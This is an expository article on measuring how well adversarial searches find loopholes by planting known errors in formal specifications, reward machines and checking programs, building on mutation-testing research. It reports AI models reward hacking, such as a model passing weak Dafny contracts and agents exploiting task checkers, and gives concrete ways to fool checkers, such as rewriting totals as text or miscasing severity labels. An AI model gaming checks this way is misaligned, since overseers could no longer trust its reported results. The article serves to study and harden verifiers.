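# Planting known errors in formal specifications to measure how many loopholes an automated search finds

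## What the measurement is and where it comes from

A formal specification states, in a language with exact rules, which behaviours of a system count as success. It may be a formula of temporal logic, a reward machine (a small automaton that gives reward as a task advances) or a program that checks finished work. A computer applies the specification as written, so there can be loopholes, which are feasible behaviours that satisfy the specification but violate the intent behind it. Loopholes occur in real training runs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a language model was rewarded for writing code in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks each program against a written contract. Some contracts were too weak, and the model received high reward for code that met them without doing the intended task.

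Developers can look for loopholes with an adversarial search, meaning any automated method that hunts for behaviours that satisfy a specification but not its intent. When such a search finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) describes a large search in which AI agents tried to get past the checking programs of 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the tasks as intended. After more than 40,000 trials, 395 tasks had shown at least one exploit, and a further round confirmed 331 of them. The first round found no exploit in the other 1,465 tasks, but that result can't distinguish sound checkers from a poor search. Even when a search does find a loophole, others may remain. One task in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) allowed separate attacks through fake packages, fake processes and fake binaries, so fixing one loophole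 would have left the others open.

When a search finds no loopholes in a specification, the specification may be sound or the search may be poor. Planted errors help tell which. Evaluators take a specification they trust, deliberately add errors that open known loopholes, and count how many the search finds. Suppose another specification has a 50% chance of containing a loophole, and the search finds none there. If the search finds 90% of planted loopholes, and would find real ones equally often, the chance that a loophole remains drops to about 9%. If it finds only 10% of both, the chance drops only to about 47%, so the empty result is very weak evidence that the specification is sound.

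### Temporal operators and a running example

Temporal logic describes how a system behaves over time. A run of the system is a trace, a sequence of steps, and at each step certain basic statements are true or false. Tasks for robots and software agents usually end, so the traces here are finite. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the exact meaning of the operators in this setting. In the letter notation common among users of verification tools, and with a delivery robot as the example, they are:

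- **G** ("globally"): G ¬h holds if the robot is outside the hazard zone now and at every later step to the end.
- **F** ("finally"): F d holds if the robot delivers its parcel now or at some later step before the trace ends.
- **X** ("next"): X s holds if there is a next step and the robot stands still at it. At the last step X s is false, because nothing follows.
- **U** ("until"): ¬d U p holds if the robot picks up the parcel at some step (p) and makes no delivery before that step.

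The signs ¬, ∧ and → stand for "not", "and" and "if … then". With them one can write down a small but complete task: deliver, never enter the hazard zone, and after every alarm eventually stop. As a formula this is

F d ∧ G ¬h ∧ G(a → F s)

where a means that an alarm sounds. A trace in which the alarm sounds at step 1, the robot stops at step 2 and delivers at step 3 satisfies all three parts, provided it never touches the hazard zone. The formula is lenient in places. Since F counts the present step, a robot that happens to be standing still when the alarm sounds has already complied, and a single stop late in the run answers any number of earlier alarms. For the purposes of the measurement this leniency is part of the intent. The formula serves as the reference specification, the trusted version against which everything else is judged.

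Deleting the middle part leaves F d ∧ G(a → F s). A robot that takes a short cut through the hazard zone at step 1 and delivers at step 2, with no alarm along the way, satisfies this formula. The deletion is a planted error. The short cut is a witness, meaning a concrete behaviour that satisfies the changed specification and violates the reference specification. It is also a loophole if the robot can physically make the trip. If a wall closes off the hazard zone, the same deletion changes only the text of the specification.

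Omissions like this one are realistic. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to write formal specifications for real software repairs, and only 56% of the specifications passed an adversarial audit. Those that failed usually constrained only part of the required behaviour.

### Mutation analysis of software tests

Planting small errors is an old technique in software testing, called mutation analysis. The tester makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the existing tests on every copy. These changed copies are called mutants. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program, and a mutant that no test kills survives. For example, if a program grants a discount when a customer's age is below 18, and a mutant grants it at 18 or below, tests with customers aged 10 and 30 don't kill the mutant,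 but a test with a customer aged exactly 18 does. The rule that produced this change, "replace one comparison sign with another", is called a mutation operator.

Gay and Salahirad's *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* defines the mutation score as the number of killed mutants divided by the number of all mutants. Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original on every input. No test can kill them, so they lower the score however good the tests are, and no general procedure can recognise all of them.

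Real mistakes are often larger and messier than such trivial changes. The usual argument that tests which catch the trivial changes are also useful against real mistakes goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), and it has two parts. The first is the competent-programmer hypothesis, that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct!" (1978 article, quoted in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, 2021). The second is the coupling effect, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward's observation that in many cases tests that uncover simple errors also uncover much more complex ones. Researchers still dispute how far either holds.

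Two years later Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, turned both ideas into exact questions. Let f be the function the programmer meant to compute, P the program, and Φ the set of programs close to P. The competent-programmer hypothesis then becomes the assumption that either P computes f or some program in Φ does. Suppose a set of test inputs D meets two conditions:

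1. P gives the intended answer f(x) on every x in D.
2. Every program Q in Φ either computes the same function as P or differs from P on some x in D.

Under the assumption, P must be correct, because any nearby program that computes something else gives a wrong answer on at least one test. Since Φ may be enormous, Budd and his co-authors picked out a small subset μ, the mutants, and asked whether tests that separate P from everything in μ also separate it from everything in Φ. The coupling effect, stated exactly, is the claim that they do.

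Coupling has been proved for one narrow class of programs, decision tables. Each rule in a decision table lists conditions (yes, no or "don't care") and the actions to take when the conditions hold. A mutant replaces a single "don't care" with a yes or a no. If, among other assumptions, every rule has its own distinct set of actions, tests that exercise every rule and kill all the non-equivalent mutants rule out every other table with the same conditions and actions. The report containing the proof also gives a counterexample for when the assumption about distinct actions is dropped. Two tables over four conditions give different results on one input but agree on a set of eight inputs large enough to kill every mutant of the first table. So even for decision tables, coupling has to be established for a given class of errors and a given class of tests, and it can't simply be assumed to hold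 for formal specifications.

### The move to formal specifications

Researchers began mutating specifications as well as programs well before anyone worried about AI systems exploiting them. Black, Okun and Yesha, in *Mutation of Model Checker Specifications for Test Generation and Evaluation*, credit early work to Gopal and Budd, who mutated specifications in predicate calculus, and to Woodward, who mutated algebraic ones. The most relevant work here is Ammann and Black's *A Specification-Based Coverage Metric to Evaluate Test Sets* (1999). They mutated temporal-logic formulas and used a model checker for the comparisons. A model checker is a program that explores every reachable state of a finite state machine and determines whether a formula holds of it. They justified their approach by assuming a "competent specifier hypothesis", analogous to the one about programmers, which holds that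 an analyst's specification is likely to be close to what the analyst wants.

Ammann and Black's example was a safety system for a nuclear reactor that injects reserve water when pressure falls too low. They restated the transitions of its state machine as temporal-logic formulas, to have plenty of text to mutate, and then applied one small change at a time. One formula requires, roughly, that if pressure is too low and the reset switch is off, then turning the switch on cancels any manual override. One mutant of this formula replaces "too low" with "high". They then turned each test into a tiny state machine that could only follow that test, and used the model checker to compare it with each mutant. A test killed a mutant if the mutant formula was false for the test's trace.

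In the most detailed version of the example, this produced 1,131 mutant formulas. The model checker found that 307 were true of the whole system, so no valid test could kill them, and Ammann and Black dropped them from the count. This check is automatic for a finite state machine, which is an advantage over program mutation. They then scored a set of four tests that covered every element of the system's requirement tables, a perfect result by that older measure. The four tests killed 577 of the remaining 824 mutants, or 70%. If the unkillable mutants had been counted, the same tests would have scored 51%.

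Ammann and Black's method can miss mutants that open loopholes, because its tests are all legitimate behaviours of the system, and a legitimate behaviour can only expose a mutant that wrongly forbids it. Deleting G ¬h from the robot's specification forbids nothing new, since every trace that satisfied the original still satisfies the shortened formula. Their procedure would therefore discard this mutant as unkillable, though it opens the most obvious loophole in the example.

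Black, Ammann and Ding (2002), in *Model Checkers in Software Testing*, made the distinction explicit for mutated state machines. A trace kills the mutant if the original allows it but the mutant does not, because the mutant then lacks some required behaviour. A trace excludes the mutant if the mutant allows it but the original does not. A mutant can differ from the original in either or both of these ways. If both allow exactly the same traces, the mutant is equivalent.

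The robot's specification gives an example of each. Removing "a →" from its last part leaves G F s, which on a finite trace requires only that the robot be standing still at the last step. This is stricter than the original requirement because it applies whether or not an alarm has sounded. A run without alarms that ends with the robot in motion kills the mutant, and no run can exclude it. Removing G ¬h makes the specification looser, so the trip through the hazard zone excludes that mutant and no run can kill it.

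The 2002 report set aside mutants that tests can exclude but not kill, because a correct implementation never executes the relevant traces. This is reasonable for ordinary testing, but the report noted an exception for safety testing, where testers may want to attempt dangerous actions to confirm that the system refuses them. A search for loopholes always falls under that exception. It looks for feasible traces that are in T′ but not in T, so it cannot detect a planted error that only makes the specification stricter.

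### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

Recent work on AI systems and verified software uses planted changes in at least three ways, which differ in what the experimenter alters. Each is used to answer a different question, so a result from one does not answer the others.

The measurement described here tests the search by planting errors in a specification and then searching for behaviour that exploits them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) reports the closest published experiment with AI reward checkers. Ray wrote deliberately buggy checkers for arithmetic answers, structured requests to software tools and short programs, and paired each with a stricter reference checker. An answer that the buggy checker accepted and the strict one rejected counted as an exploit candidate, which is equivalent to a witness. A search given only the buggy checker's reward found an exploit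 within two queries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, and within four queries in all 100. These results somewhat overstate the search's ability, since it drew its answers from a fixed pool of templates. Ray reported rates over answers and over trials, so the experiment does not show what share of the planted bugs the search exposed.

**One method changes the behaviour and checks whether the specification rejects it.** For the robot, this would mean bending a correct route through the hazard zone and checking that the formula rejects it. Amaral and Mendes (2025) did this for Dafny in *MutDafny*. Their tool applies 40 mutation operators to program code and flags any mutant that still passes verification, since the contract may be too weak. They ran it on 794 real programs, inspected a subset of the flagged mutants by hand, and identified five weak specifications. Ma and colleagues use a similar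 check as an entry requirement for their benchmark, where the specification must reject small changes to a correct implementation. This method can find genuine loopholes, but only among behaviours a few edits away from a correct one, and it doesn't show how well another search would have done.

**Adding an exploitable feature to the environment.** This method tests whether an agent will cheat when cheating is easy. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a wrapper that adds known opportunities to cheat to an existing task without changing its reward function. A typical opportunity is a hidden file containing the solution. If the agent reads the file, the wrapper records a hack, so nobody has to interpret the agent's behaviour afterwards. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same principle to command-line tasks. For the robot, the equivalent would be an unguarded switch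 that marks parcels as delivered. A low rate of hacking is weak evidence about how well the agent would search for loopholes if asked, because an agent that leaves the switch alone may have failed to notice it, or may have noticed it and declined to use it.

### The steps of the measurement

The experimenter first chooses a reference specification and checks that it is trustworthy, then applies mutation operators to produce many changed versions, each with one planted error. The experimenter discards versions whose errors open no loophole. The adversarial search runs on each remaining version without access to the reference, and the experimenter tests every behaviour it returns against both specifications. A behaviour counts as a witness only if it is feasible, satisfies the changed version and violates the reference. The search's detection rate is the share of loophole-opening errors for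 which it produced a witness. From that rate the experimenter can try to estimate how many loopholes the search misses when the errors are indigenous, meaning that an author made them unknowingly, much as Harlan Mills's error seeding estimated the bugs left in a program. The estimate assumes that planted errors are about as hard to find as indigenous ones, which needs a separate test.

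## Choosing and checking the reference specification

An adversarial search may return thousands of behaviours, and the experimenter needs to know which of them exploit a planted error. With a trusted reference specification, a computer can identify those behaviours, so nobody has to check each one by hand.

The measurement treats the reference specification as the developer's intent. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) points out that nobody can prove a specification correct, because it is itself the formal expression of what a developer wants. The paper calls a specification too weak if it allows some undesired behaviour and too strong if it rules out some desired behaviour. Either fault in the reference distorts the detection rate.

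A reference that is too weak hides loopholes. Suppose the robot's owner also wants the fire doors to stay clear but never wrote this down. A robot that delivers its parcel and then parks in a fire doorway satisfies the reference, so the computer treats the run as a success. A search that finds this behaviour has found a real loophole, but the loophole isn't counted. Planting more errors won't help, because each one is judged against the same incomplete reference.

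If the reference is too strong, a search can get credit for loopholes that don't exist. For example, suppose the owner allows the robot to cross the hazard zone while the machinery there is switched off. The reference G ¬h (never enter the hazard zone) then forbids some acceptable routes, and a search that returns one of them is counted as finding a loophole.

Experimenters can limit the first problem by keeping the behaviours that satisfy both specifications and having a person read a sample of them. These behaviours can't count towards the detection rate, but they may reveal a forgotten requirement.

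A specification used in a formally verified system may still be a poor reference. Goldweber and colleagues examined six real verified systems and found ten specification bugs, with at least one in each system. A good reference also comes with the means to test it. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) lists requirements for testing the checking programs of AI benchmarks, and they suit a reference specification too. They include a known correct solution, a starting state that the experimenter can restore, and a way to inspect the outcome without relying on the checker. The checker must also apply the same criteria on every run. Abrich lost 27 planned comparisons because the correct serial number for one type of form changed each time the task started.

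### Planting errors in an established specification or in the draft

Developers usually want to know how well a search would do on a draft, a new specification whose loopholes nobody has found yet. To estimate this, they can plant errors in an older, well-tested specification, measure the detection rate there, and assume that the search does about as well on the draft. Scoring is automatic, so the experimenter can plant hundreds of errors and compare several search methods on the same set. Abrich proposes such an experiment, in which a language-model agent looks for loopholes planted in copies of benchmark checkers set aside for the purpose. The plan includes three groups of tasks whose checkers already reject one of the exploits, to test whether the agent raises false alarms.

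The weakness of this design is that a detection rate measured on one specification may not carry over to another. A rate of 90% on a three-part formula about a delivery robot is weak evidence of how the search will do on a 2,000-line checking program that reads a database. Drafts are also likely to be rougher than established specifications, and their loopholes may be easier to find. If the search uses a language model and the established specification is public, the model may have been trained on the original and identify what is missing, which would make the detection rate too high.

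The experimenter can instead plant the errors in the draft itself and use the unaltered draft as the reference. For example, a draft might read F d ∧ G(a → F s) because its author forgot the hazard zone. The experimenter deletes the part about alarms, leaving only F d. If the search returns a run in which the robot hears an alarm and never stops, the unaltered draft rejects it and the computer records a witness for the planted error. If the search returns the short cut through the hazard zone, both versions accept it, so only a person who knows what the owner wants can tell that the run exploits an indigenous error.

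Planting errors in the draft itself avoids having to assume that a rate measured on one specification applies to another. The same runs also yield both planted and indigenous errors, which some estimates of the remaining loopholes require. However, this approach requires human judgement. In the *MutDafny* study, Amaral, Mendes and Campos needed less than two minutes per case to judge small altered Dafny programs, and still couldn't decide about roughly one case in six. For larger systems, Goldweber and colleagues report between tens of minutes and hours of work on each lead. Both groups were judging altered programs or specifications, but a person who reads the search's output must also decide whether the author meant to allow something.

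Indigenous errors can also keep a search from reporting planted ones. If the short cut through the hazard zone is the easiest exploit, a search that stops at its first success may return it for every changed version of the draft. The computer would then record a miss for every planted error, even though the search was working well. The experimenter can let the search continue after its first success, or repair each confirmed indigenous error and start again.

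The established specification is the better choice for developing a search or comparing several, where the experimenter needs many repetitions and can't pay for a judge each time. It also suits a team that writes many similar drafts. Planting errors in the draft makes more sense when a single specification matters a great deal, differs from anything the team has tested before, and has an author available to answer questions. The literature seems to contain no direct comparison of the two designs, so this advice rests on argument.

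### Testing the reference by altering correct work

Before planting errors in the specification, the experimenter can make a small change meant to break correct behaviour or code and check that the specification rejects the result. If the specification accepts it, the change may have made no difference, the specification's author may have meant to leave that choice open, or the specification may have a gap.

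The *MutDafny* tool made 118,458 altered versions of 794 programs. Counting only valid versions on which the verifier reached a verdict in time, a program's specification rejected 82% on average. The share was about 72% when all programs were pooled, because programs with many altered versions tended to have lower rejection rates. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of the versions that the specifications accepted, drawn from 24 files, by hand. Of these, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, 77 pointed to weak specifications, and 50 remained unclear.

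The 77 survivors came from only five weak specifications, so a count of survivors greatly exaggerates the number of gaps. One of the five was for a program that should return the elements two arrays share. It required every returned element to be in both arrays but didn't require the program to return every shared element, so a program that always returned an empty list passed. Another specification, for inserting a value into a search tree, required a valid tree afterwards but didn't require the new value to be in it. Either would make a poor reference. If a search exploited a planted error by returning an empty list, the reference would also accept the empty list, and the search would get no credit.

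Sorting survivors by hand is slow. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) automated part of the work by using the program's ordinary tests. The specification, code and tests all derive from the same requirements, but ideally different people write them, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear in all three. If an altered program satisfies the specification but fails a test, the specification is missing an intended behaviour that the test checks. If the altered program passes tests that cover the changed behaviour, whoever wrote the specification probably left that behaviour open on purpose. If no test covers it, a person has to decide whether the omission was intended.

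Ji applied the method to two systems with extensive formal specifications:

- **Diem**, a payment network. Ji's tool found 404 places in the code to alter, and 16 altered versions satisfied the specification. Thirteen of them revealed real omissions, which have since been fixed. In one, the code no longer increased an account's sequence number after a transaction, which would let an attacker replay old transactions. The specification accepted this, and an ordinary unit test caught it. The tests settled 10 of the 16 cases without human help.
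- **s2n**, Amazon's implementation of the protocol that secures web connections. With 6,772 places to alter, trying every combination was out of the question, so the tool kept building on altered versions that came closer to passing verification. In 72 hours it found 348 that passed. Ji examined 22 and confirmed gaps in 21 cases. The sample favoured versions that failed a test, so the other 326 probably contain a smaller share of real gaps.

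A faulty version may also be rejected only because the prover ran out of time. In an early use of the reverse test, Bugrara (2019), in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, wrote 32 faulty versions of a smart contract that releases money only with several owners' signatures, and checked that an automatic prover failed to verify each one. For one version, the prover ran out of time on six of the specification's seven rules. Bugrara counted this as a failure to prove because each rule had taken less than an hour on the correct contract and the limit was three hours. That is a sensible spot check, but a time-out doesn't show that the specification forbids the fault.

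Ji describes a similar problem with loops. Automatic verifiers often need hints about what stays true on each pass through a loop, and these hints may no longer hold once the loop changes. The verifier then rejects the altered program even if the specification's requirements would allow it. Amaral and colleagues excluded time-outs from their score, but Dafny also relies on such hints, so their 82% may include some of these rejections. The robot's formula avoids both problems when the experimenter checks it on recorded runs, since a computer can always determine whether a finite trace satisfies it.

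Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues (2023) applied the reverse test to temporal logic in *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking*. They altered formal models of two systems by changing one operator or value at a time, then used a model checker to see which altered models still satisfied the specification. For a mine-pump controller, about 61% of 88 altered models violated the specification of twelve formulas. For ADAPRO, a software framework from the particle physics laboratory CERN, only about 40% of 406 altered models violated the specification of seventeen formulas.

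Cordy and colleagues also counted how many altered models each formula rejected, which is a useful check on a reference specification. No mine-pump formula rejected much more than a third of them, and two rejected none. A formula that rejects none may be trivial, or it may guard against faults that small alterations don't produce.

Some of the surviving models were probably harmless. If an altered model can do only things that the original could already do, no formula that holds for the original can reject it. For example, making the robot's controller avoid one corridor removes some routes and adds none. Cordy and colleagues skipped statements such as print commands but did not screen out every harmless alteration, so the survival rates of 39% and 60% overstate the gaps. They plan to automatically generate new formulas that the original model satisfies and the survivors violate. They warn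 that a specification strengthened in this way should not describe every detail of the implementation. Such a specification would be too strong to use as a reference, because the computer would score acceptable behaviours as witnesses.

In Goldweber and colleagues' method, the developer writes down an incorrect result and tries to prove that the specification rejects it. For a program that sorts numbers, the input might be 42, 1, 500 and the incorrect result 42, 500, which is in ascending order but has lost a number. A specification that requires only ascending order accepts this result, so the proof fails and the developer has a concrete counterexample. Developers can also guard against a reference that is too strong by writing down correct results and proving that the specification accepts them.

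Checking in both directions revealed three errors in the specification of QBFT, a protocol by which computers agree on the next block of a blockchain. The specification described what a dishonest participant could do. One error restricted that participant too much, and the other two made the specification too weak. The errors largely cancelled out, so the proof of the whole system still succeeded.

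The QBFT errors were three of the ten bugs that Goldweber and colleagues found in real systems. They also tested eight smaller specifications, which included deliberate errors. Five of the ten bugs were first found with a check that takes very little effort. It tests whether a specification constrains all of a program's output and whether those constraints depend on the input. The specification in Amazon's encryption library would have allowed an encryption routine that returned a single zero byte whatever the message. It makes sense to run this check first, since it needs neither a proof nor a working program.

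A test that changes the specification but not the program revealed the remaining two bugs. The tool tries versions of the specification that are not simply weaker than the original and looks for any that the program still satisfies. Such a version shows that the original specification permits something the program never does, and the developer has to decide whether that is intended. Goldweber and colleagues found 61 versions that the program still satisfied and judged 13 to be false leads.

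### Postconditions and frame conditions

A specification can require all the right work and still allow changes that nobody asked for. In program verification, a postcondition states what must be true when the work is done, for example that parcel 17 is with its recipient. A frame condition states what must stay the same, for example that every other parcel is still in its place. Frame conditions are easy to forget because an author thinking about the task has little reason to list everything that should not change.

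Abrich tested both halves in the checking programs of two benchmarks for AI agents. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as payment and music apps, and in WorkArena agents fill in forms and place orders in business software. Abrich edited correct runs by hand and inspected the stored data independently of the checker. Abrich counted a pass as a confirmed false positive only if this inspection showed that the edit had produced the wrong outcome.

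| Edit to a correct run | AppWorld | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 runs, all rejected | 93 runs, 84 rejected, 9 harmless passes |
| Unrequested change | 48 runs, 9 rejected, 6 confirmed false positives, 33 unconfirmed passes | 36 valid pairs, all 36 edited runs passed |

The nine harmless passes in WorkArena came from runs that skipped a field whose default value was already correct. In the 33 unconfirmed AppWorld passes, Abrich repeated the last action of a correct run, but this added no change that the independent inspection could count.

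One of the AppWorld tasks asks an agent to request money from colleagues who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich's edited run sent one of them twice and still passed, because the checker matched requests to people without counting the requests. The WorkArena checker looks for unrequested changes to a form, using a script that sets a flag on the page when someone fills in a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, and the flag is usually gone by the time the checker looks for it. When the checker ran after every field entry instead, it caught extra fields that the run filled in first, but it still passed all eight runs that filled in an extra text or reference field last.

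The table shows excellent results for the checkers on postconditions and poor results on frame conditions. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checkers' source code, so this contrast partly reflects where Abrich looked, as the paper acknowledges. The counts also overstate the number of independent tests. The six AppWorld runs come from two task templates with three variants each, and variants of a template almost always received the same verdict. The 36 WorkArena pairs cover 12 fields on two types of form, and another 48 planned pairs gave no usable result. The audit shows that these gaps exist but not how common they are.

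Agents do make the payment-request mistake on their own. Among 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 sent the same request twice, and in six of these the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed their checks, some because their tasks did have a test that counted the requests.

If either checker were the reference, a search could exploit a planted error by sending a duplicate payment request or filling in an extra field, and the computer would not count the exploit. Both gaps were easy to close once Abrich knew about them. The AppWorld checkers rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs when given a rule that counted new records. A WorkArena checker that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

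Such repairs cover only the gap that prompted them. Abrich also ran the repaired AppWorld checkers on 13 older agent runs that the original checkers had passed. In one of these runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked, and the repaired checker accepted it too. As a broader remedy, Abrich suggests comparing the entire final state with the expected one. But some differences, such as timestamps, are legitimate, and some tasks have several correct outcomes. An experimenter who builds a reference this way has to list the permitted differences beforehand, or the computer will score harmless runs as witnesses.

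## Choosing which errors to plant

Once the reference specification is ready, the experimenter needs mutation operators, the rules that generate planted errors. A search may find nearly every deleted requirement but few misplaced parentheses, so its average detection rate depends on which operators the experimenter chooses and how many errors each one generates.

### A catalogue for temporal formulas

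The table applies the common types of error to the delivery robot's specification, F d ∧ G ¬h ∧ G(a → F s). Each row changes only one part. An error loosens the specification if it only allows extra runs, and tightens it if it only excludes runs. Some errors allow extra runs and also exclude others.

| Error | Original part | Changed part | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | F d ∧ G ¬h | G ¬h | Loosens | Accepts a robot that stays parked all day |
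| Wrong Boolean operator | F d ∧ G ¬h | F d ∨ G ¬h | Loosens | Accepts a delivery through the hazard zone |
| Wrong Boolean operator | a → F s | a ∧ F s | Tightens | Rejects every run that has a step without an alarm |
| Inverted implication | a → F s | F s → a | Both | Accepts a robot that never stops for alarms; rejects one that stands still on a quiet day |
| Missing temporal operator | G ¬h | ¬h | Loosens | Accepts a robot that enters the zone at step 2 |
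| Missing temporal operator | F s | s | Tightens | Rejects a robot that needs one step to brake |
| Extra temporal operator | G ¬h | G F ¬h | Loosens | Accepts a trip through the zone that ends outside it |
| Extra temporal operator | F d | G F d | Tightens | Rejects a robot that drives home after delivering |
| Wrong time index | F s | X F s | Tightens | Rejects a robot that is still when the alarm sounds but never again |
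| Wrong time index | G ¬h | X G ¬h | Both | Accepts a robot that starts inside the zone; rejects any one-step run |
| Wrong proposition | G ¬h | G ¬a | Both | Accepts a trip through the zone on a quiet day; rejects every run with an alarm |
| Misplaced parenthesis | F d ∧ G ¬h | F(d ∧ G ¬h) | Loosens | Accepts a trip through the zone before the delivery |

Most of these effects follow from a simple rule. For any formula φ, G φ implies φ, and φ implies F φ. Deleting a G or inserting an F therefore loosens a specification, while deleting an F or inserting a G tightens it. Deleting one side of an "and" or turning "and" into "or" also loosens the specification.

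The rule reverses under a negation or on the left of an implication. Suppose the robot has to respond only to alarms that sound while the machinery is running (m), so the last part reads G((a ∧ m) → F s). Deleting m now tightens the specification, because the robot must then stop for every alarm.

Wrong propositions and inverted implications usually both loosen and tighten a specification, since neither the original formula nor the altered one implies the other. Time shifts also do both when the requirement concerns a single step. Suppose the robot should stand still at the step after an alarm, G(a → X s), but the author writes G(a → s). The formula then accepts a robot that stands still during the alarm and moves at the next step, and rejects one that needs a step to brake. The misplaced parentheses in the table loosen the specification, and the opposite mistake would tighten it.

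Since an error that only tightens opens no loophole, operators that mostly tighten yield few usable errors for the effort.

### Reward machines and checking programs

Suppose a reward machine for the delivery task starts in a state called "under way". A delivery moves it to "delivered" and gives the reward. Entering the hazard zone moves it to "failed", and an alarm moves it to "must stop", which it leaves only when the robot stands still. If no transition fits an event, the machine stays in its current state.

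Deleting the transition to "failed" lets the robot cross the zone and still receive its reward, as does deleting G ¬h from the formula. Redirecting the alarm transition back to "under way" lets the robot ignore alarms. Changing a transition that leads to failure or to an extra duty usually loosens the machine, but deleting the transition that gives the reward tightens it, because no run can then succeed.

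The natural way to plant an error in a checking program is to delete one statement that rejects bad work. The checker then normally accepts whatever only that statement caught. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, did this to a program that checks the evidence behind published results. Hill deleted the program's 112 rejection statements one at a time, and for 75 of them no test failed. A set of sixteen tampered files, written to show that the program could reject bad evidence, exposed only 10 of the 112 deletions. Hill was measuring the tests of a single system, but an experimenter can use the same deletions as planted errors for a search.

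Deletion can't imitate every gap. Hill also found four forgeries by hand, and one of them exploited a check that nobody had written, so there was no rejection statement to delete. Two others suggest further operators:

- **Skipping a comparison when the data has an unexpected type.** Hill rewrote false totals as text, and the program accepted them because it compared only numbers.
- **Treating an unknown label as harmless.** The program gave any severity label it didn't recognise a weight of zero. Writing "Critical" for "critical" on failed cases, and changing "med" in the same way, brought a vulnerability score down from 0.45 to 0.

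### Operator sets from specification testing

Black, Okun and Yesha, in *Mutation Operators for Specifications*, defined an influential set of operators for temporal-logic specifications. Their operators do the following:

- replace a variable or constant with another
- negate a simple statement or a larger expression
- swap a logical connective or a comparison sign
- delete a condition
- fix a statement as always true or always false
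- move a parenthesis

Each operator had to model a plausible fault, make only one change and produce a valid formula.

Every mutant takes computing time, so Black and colleagues looked for operators they could drop. They built on Kuhn's method of comparing faults by the tests that detect them. A test detects a fault when the original expression P and the changed expression P′ have different values, written P ⊕ P′. If every test that detects one fault also detects another, a tester who covers the first fault, which is harder to detect, can skip the second.

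For example, the expression a → s means "if the alarm sounds, the robot is standing still". Replacing a with h gives h → s, which differs from the original exactly when a and h have different values and the robot is moving. Negating a gives ¬a → s, which differs from the original whenever the robot is moving. Every test that detects the replacement therefore also detects the negation.

Kuhn had proved such relations only for expressions in one standard form. Okun (2004), in *Specification Mutation for Test Generation and Analysis*, extended them to all logical expressions by splitting detection into two conditions. If an error replaces part X of a specification S with E, a test detects it when

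(X ⊕ E) ∧ dS/dX

holds. The first condition says that the old and new parts have different values. The second, dS/dX, says that a change in the value of X would change the value of S. A negation always meets the first condition, so no other change at the same place is easier to detect.

Black and colleagues also compared the operators on three small specifications, for a cruise control, a reactor safety system and a processor's stack. They generated tests from each operator's mutants and counted how many mutants from the whole set those tests killed. Replacing variables, constants and comparison signs produced the most mutants, and the resulting tests killed every mutant in the set. Deleting conditions produced 18% to 39% as many mutants, and the resulting tests killed 87% to 98% of the set. Tests from moving parentheses killed the fewest, 48% to 85%.

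These rankings are a poor guide to which errors to plant. A tester can skip easy faults because the tests for hard faults also catch the easy ones. In this measurement, the search is tried separately on each changed specification, so leaving out the easy errors would make the detection rate too low.

The relations between faults can also fail to hold for witnesses. Suppose the rule is G(a → s), and the robot keeps driving both at step 1, when the alarm sounds, and at step 2, when it is silent. If the robot never enters the hazard zone, this run is a witness for the replacement G(h → s). It is not a witness for the negation G(¬a → s), which requires the robot to stand still at step 2. A witness has to satisfy the changed formula at every step, whereas the tests of Black and colleagues need only one step at which the changed formula fails.

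The set also does not change temporal operators. Okun's reason is that changing them alters the meaning so much that the resulting tests tend to be trivial. This makes sense for building a demanding test suite, but it means the set can't be used to plant a missing "always".

*Mutation Testing for Temporal Alloy Models* (Jovanovic and Sullivan, 2023) filled this gap for Alloy, a modelling language whose solver searches for scenarios that satisfy a set of constraints. The paper's tool replaces each of six one-place temporal operators, such as "always", "eventually" and "after" (Alloy's word for "next"), with each of the other five. It also deletes these operators or inserts them in front of any formula. Other mutations change whether a set may vary over time, or whether an expression refers to the current or next state.

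The robot's formula has four temporal operators. Before screening, these rules would produce 20 swaps, more than 60 insertions and 4 deletions. If the experimenter drew planted errors at random from this pool, fewer than one in twenty would be a missing temporal operator.

### Mistakes people make

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people read and write linear temporal logic, the logic used in the robot example. Their results suggest that missing operators should make up a much larger share of the planted errors. The study had four rounds over two years. In round 1, 90 students in a logic course answered questions and wrote new ones for each other, which helped the researchers find questions that exposed misunderstandings. In round 2, 57 students answered a selection of these questions, and in round 3, 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, answered them.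 In round 4, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud as they answered.

Translations from English into logic were wrong most often: 47% of the time in round 2, 28% in round 3 and 47% in round 4. Translations from logic into English were wrong 23%, 15% and 24% of the time in the same rounds. The table counts the errors in translating English into logic, and one answer could contain several.

| Error | Round 2 (students) | Round 3 (researchers) | Round 4 (students) |
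|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or extra "always" | 47 | 7 | 10 |
| Other missing constraint | 30 | 4 | 8 |
| Misused temporal operator, usually an extra one | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct for an unintended reading of the question | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Right statement at the wrong step | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Missing or extra "eventually" | 10 | 0 | 3 |
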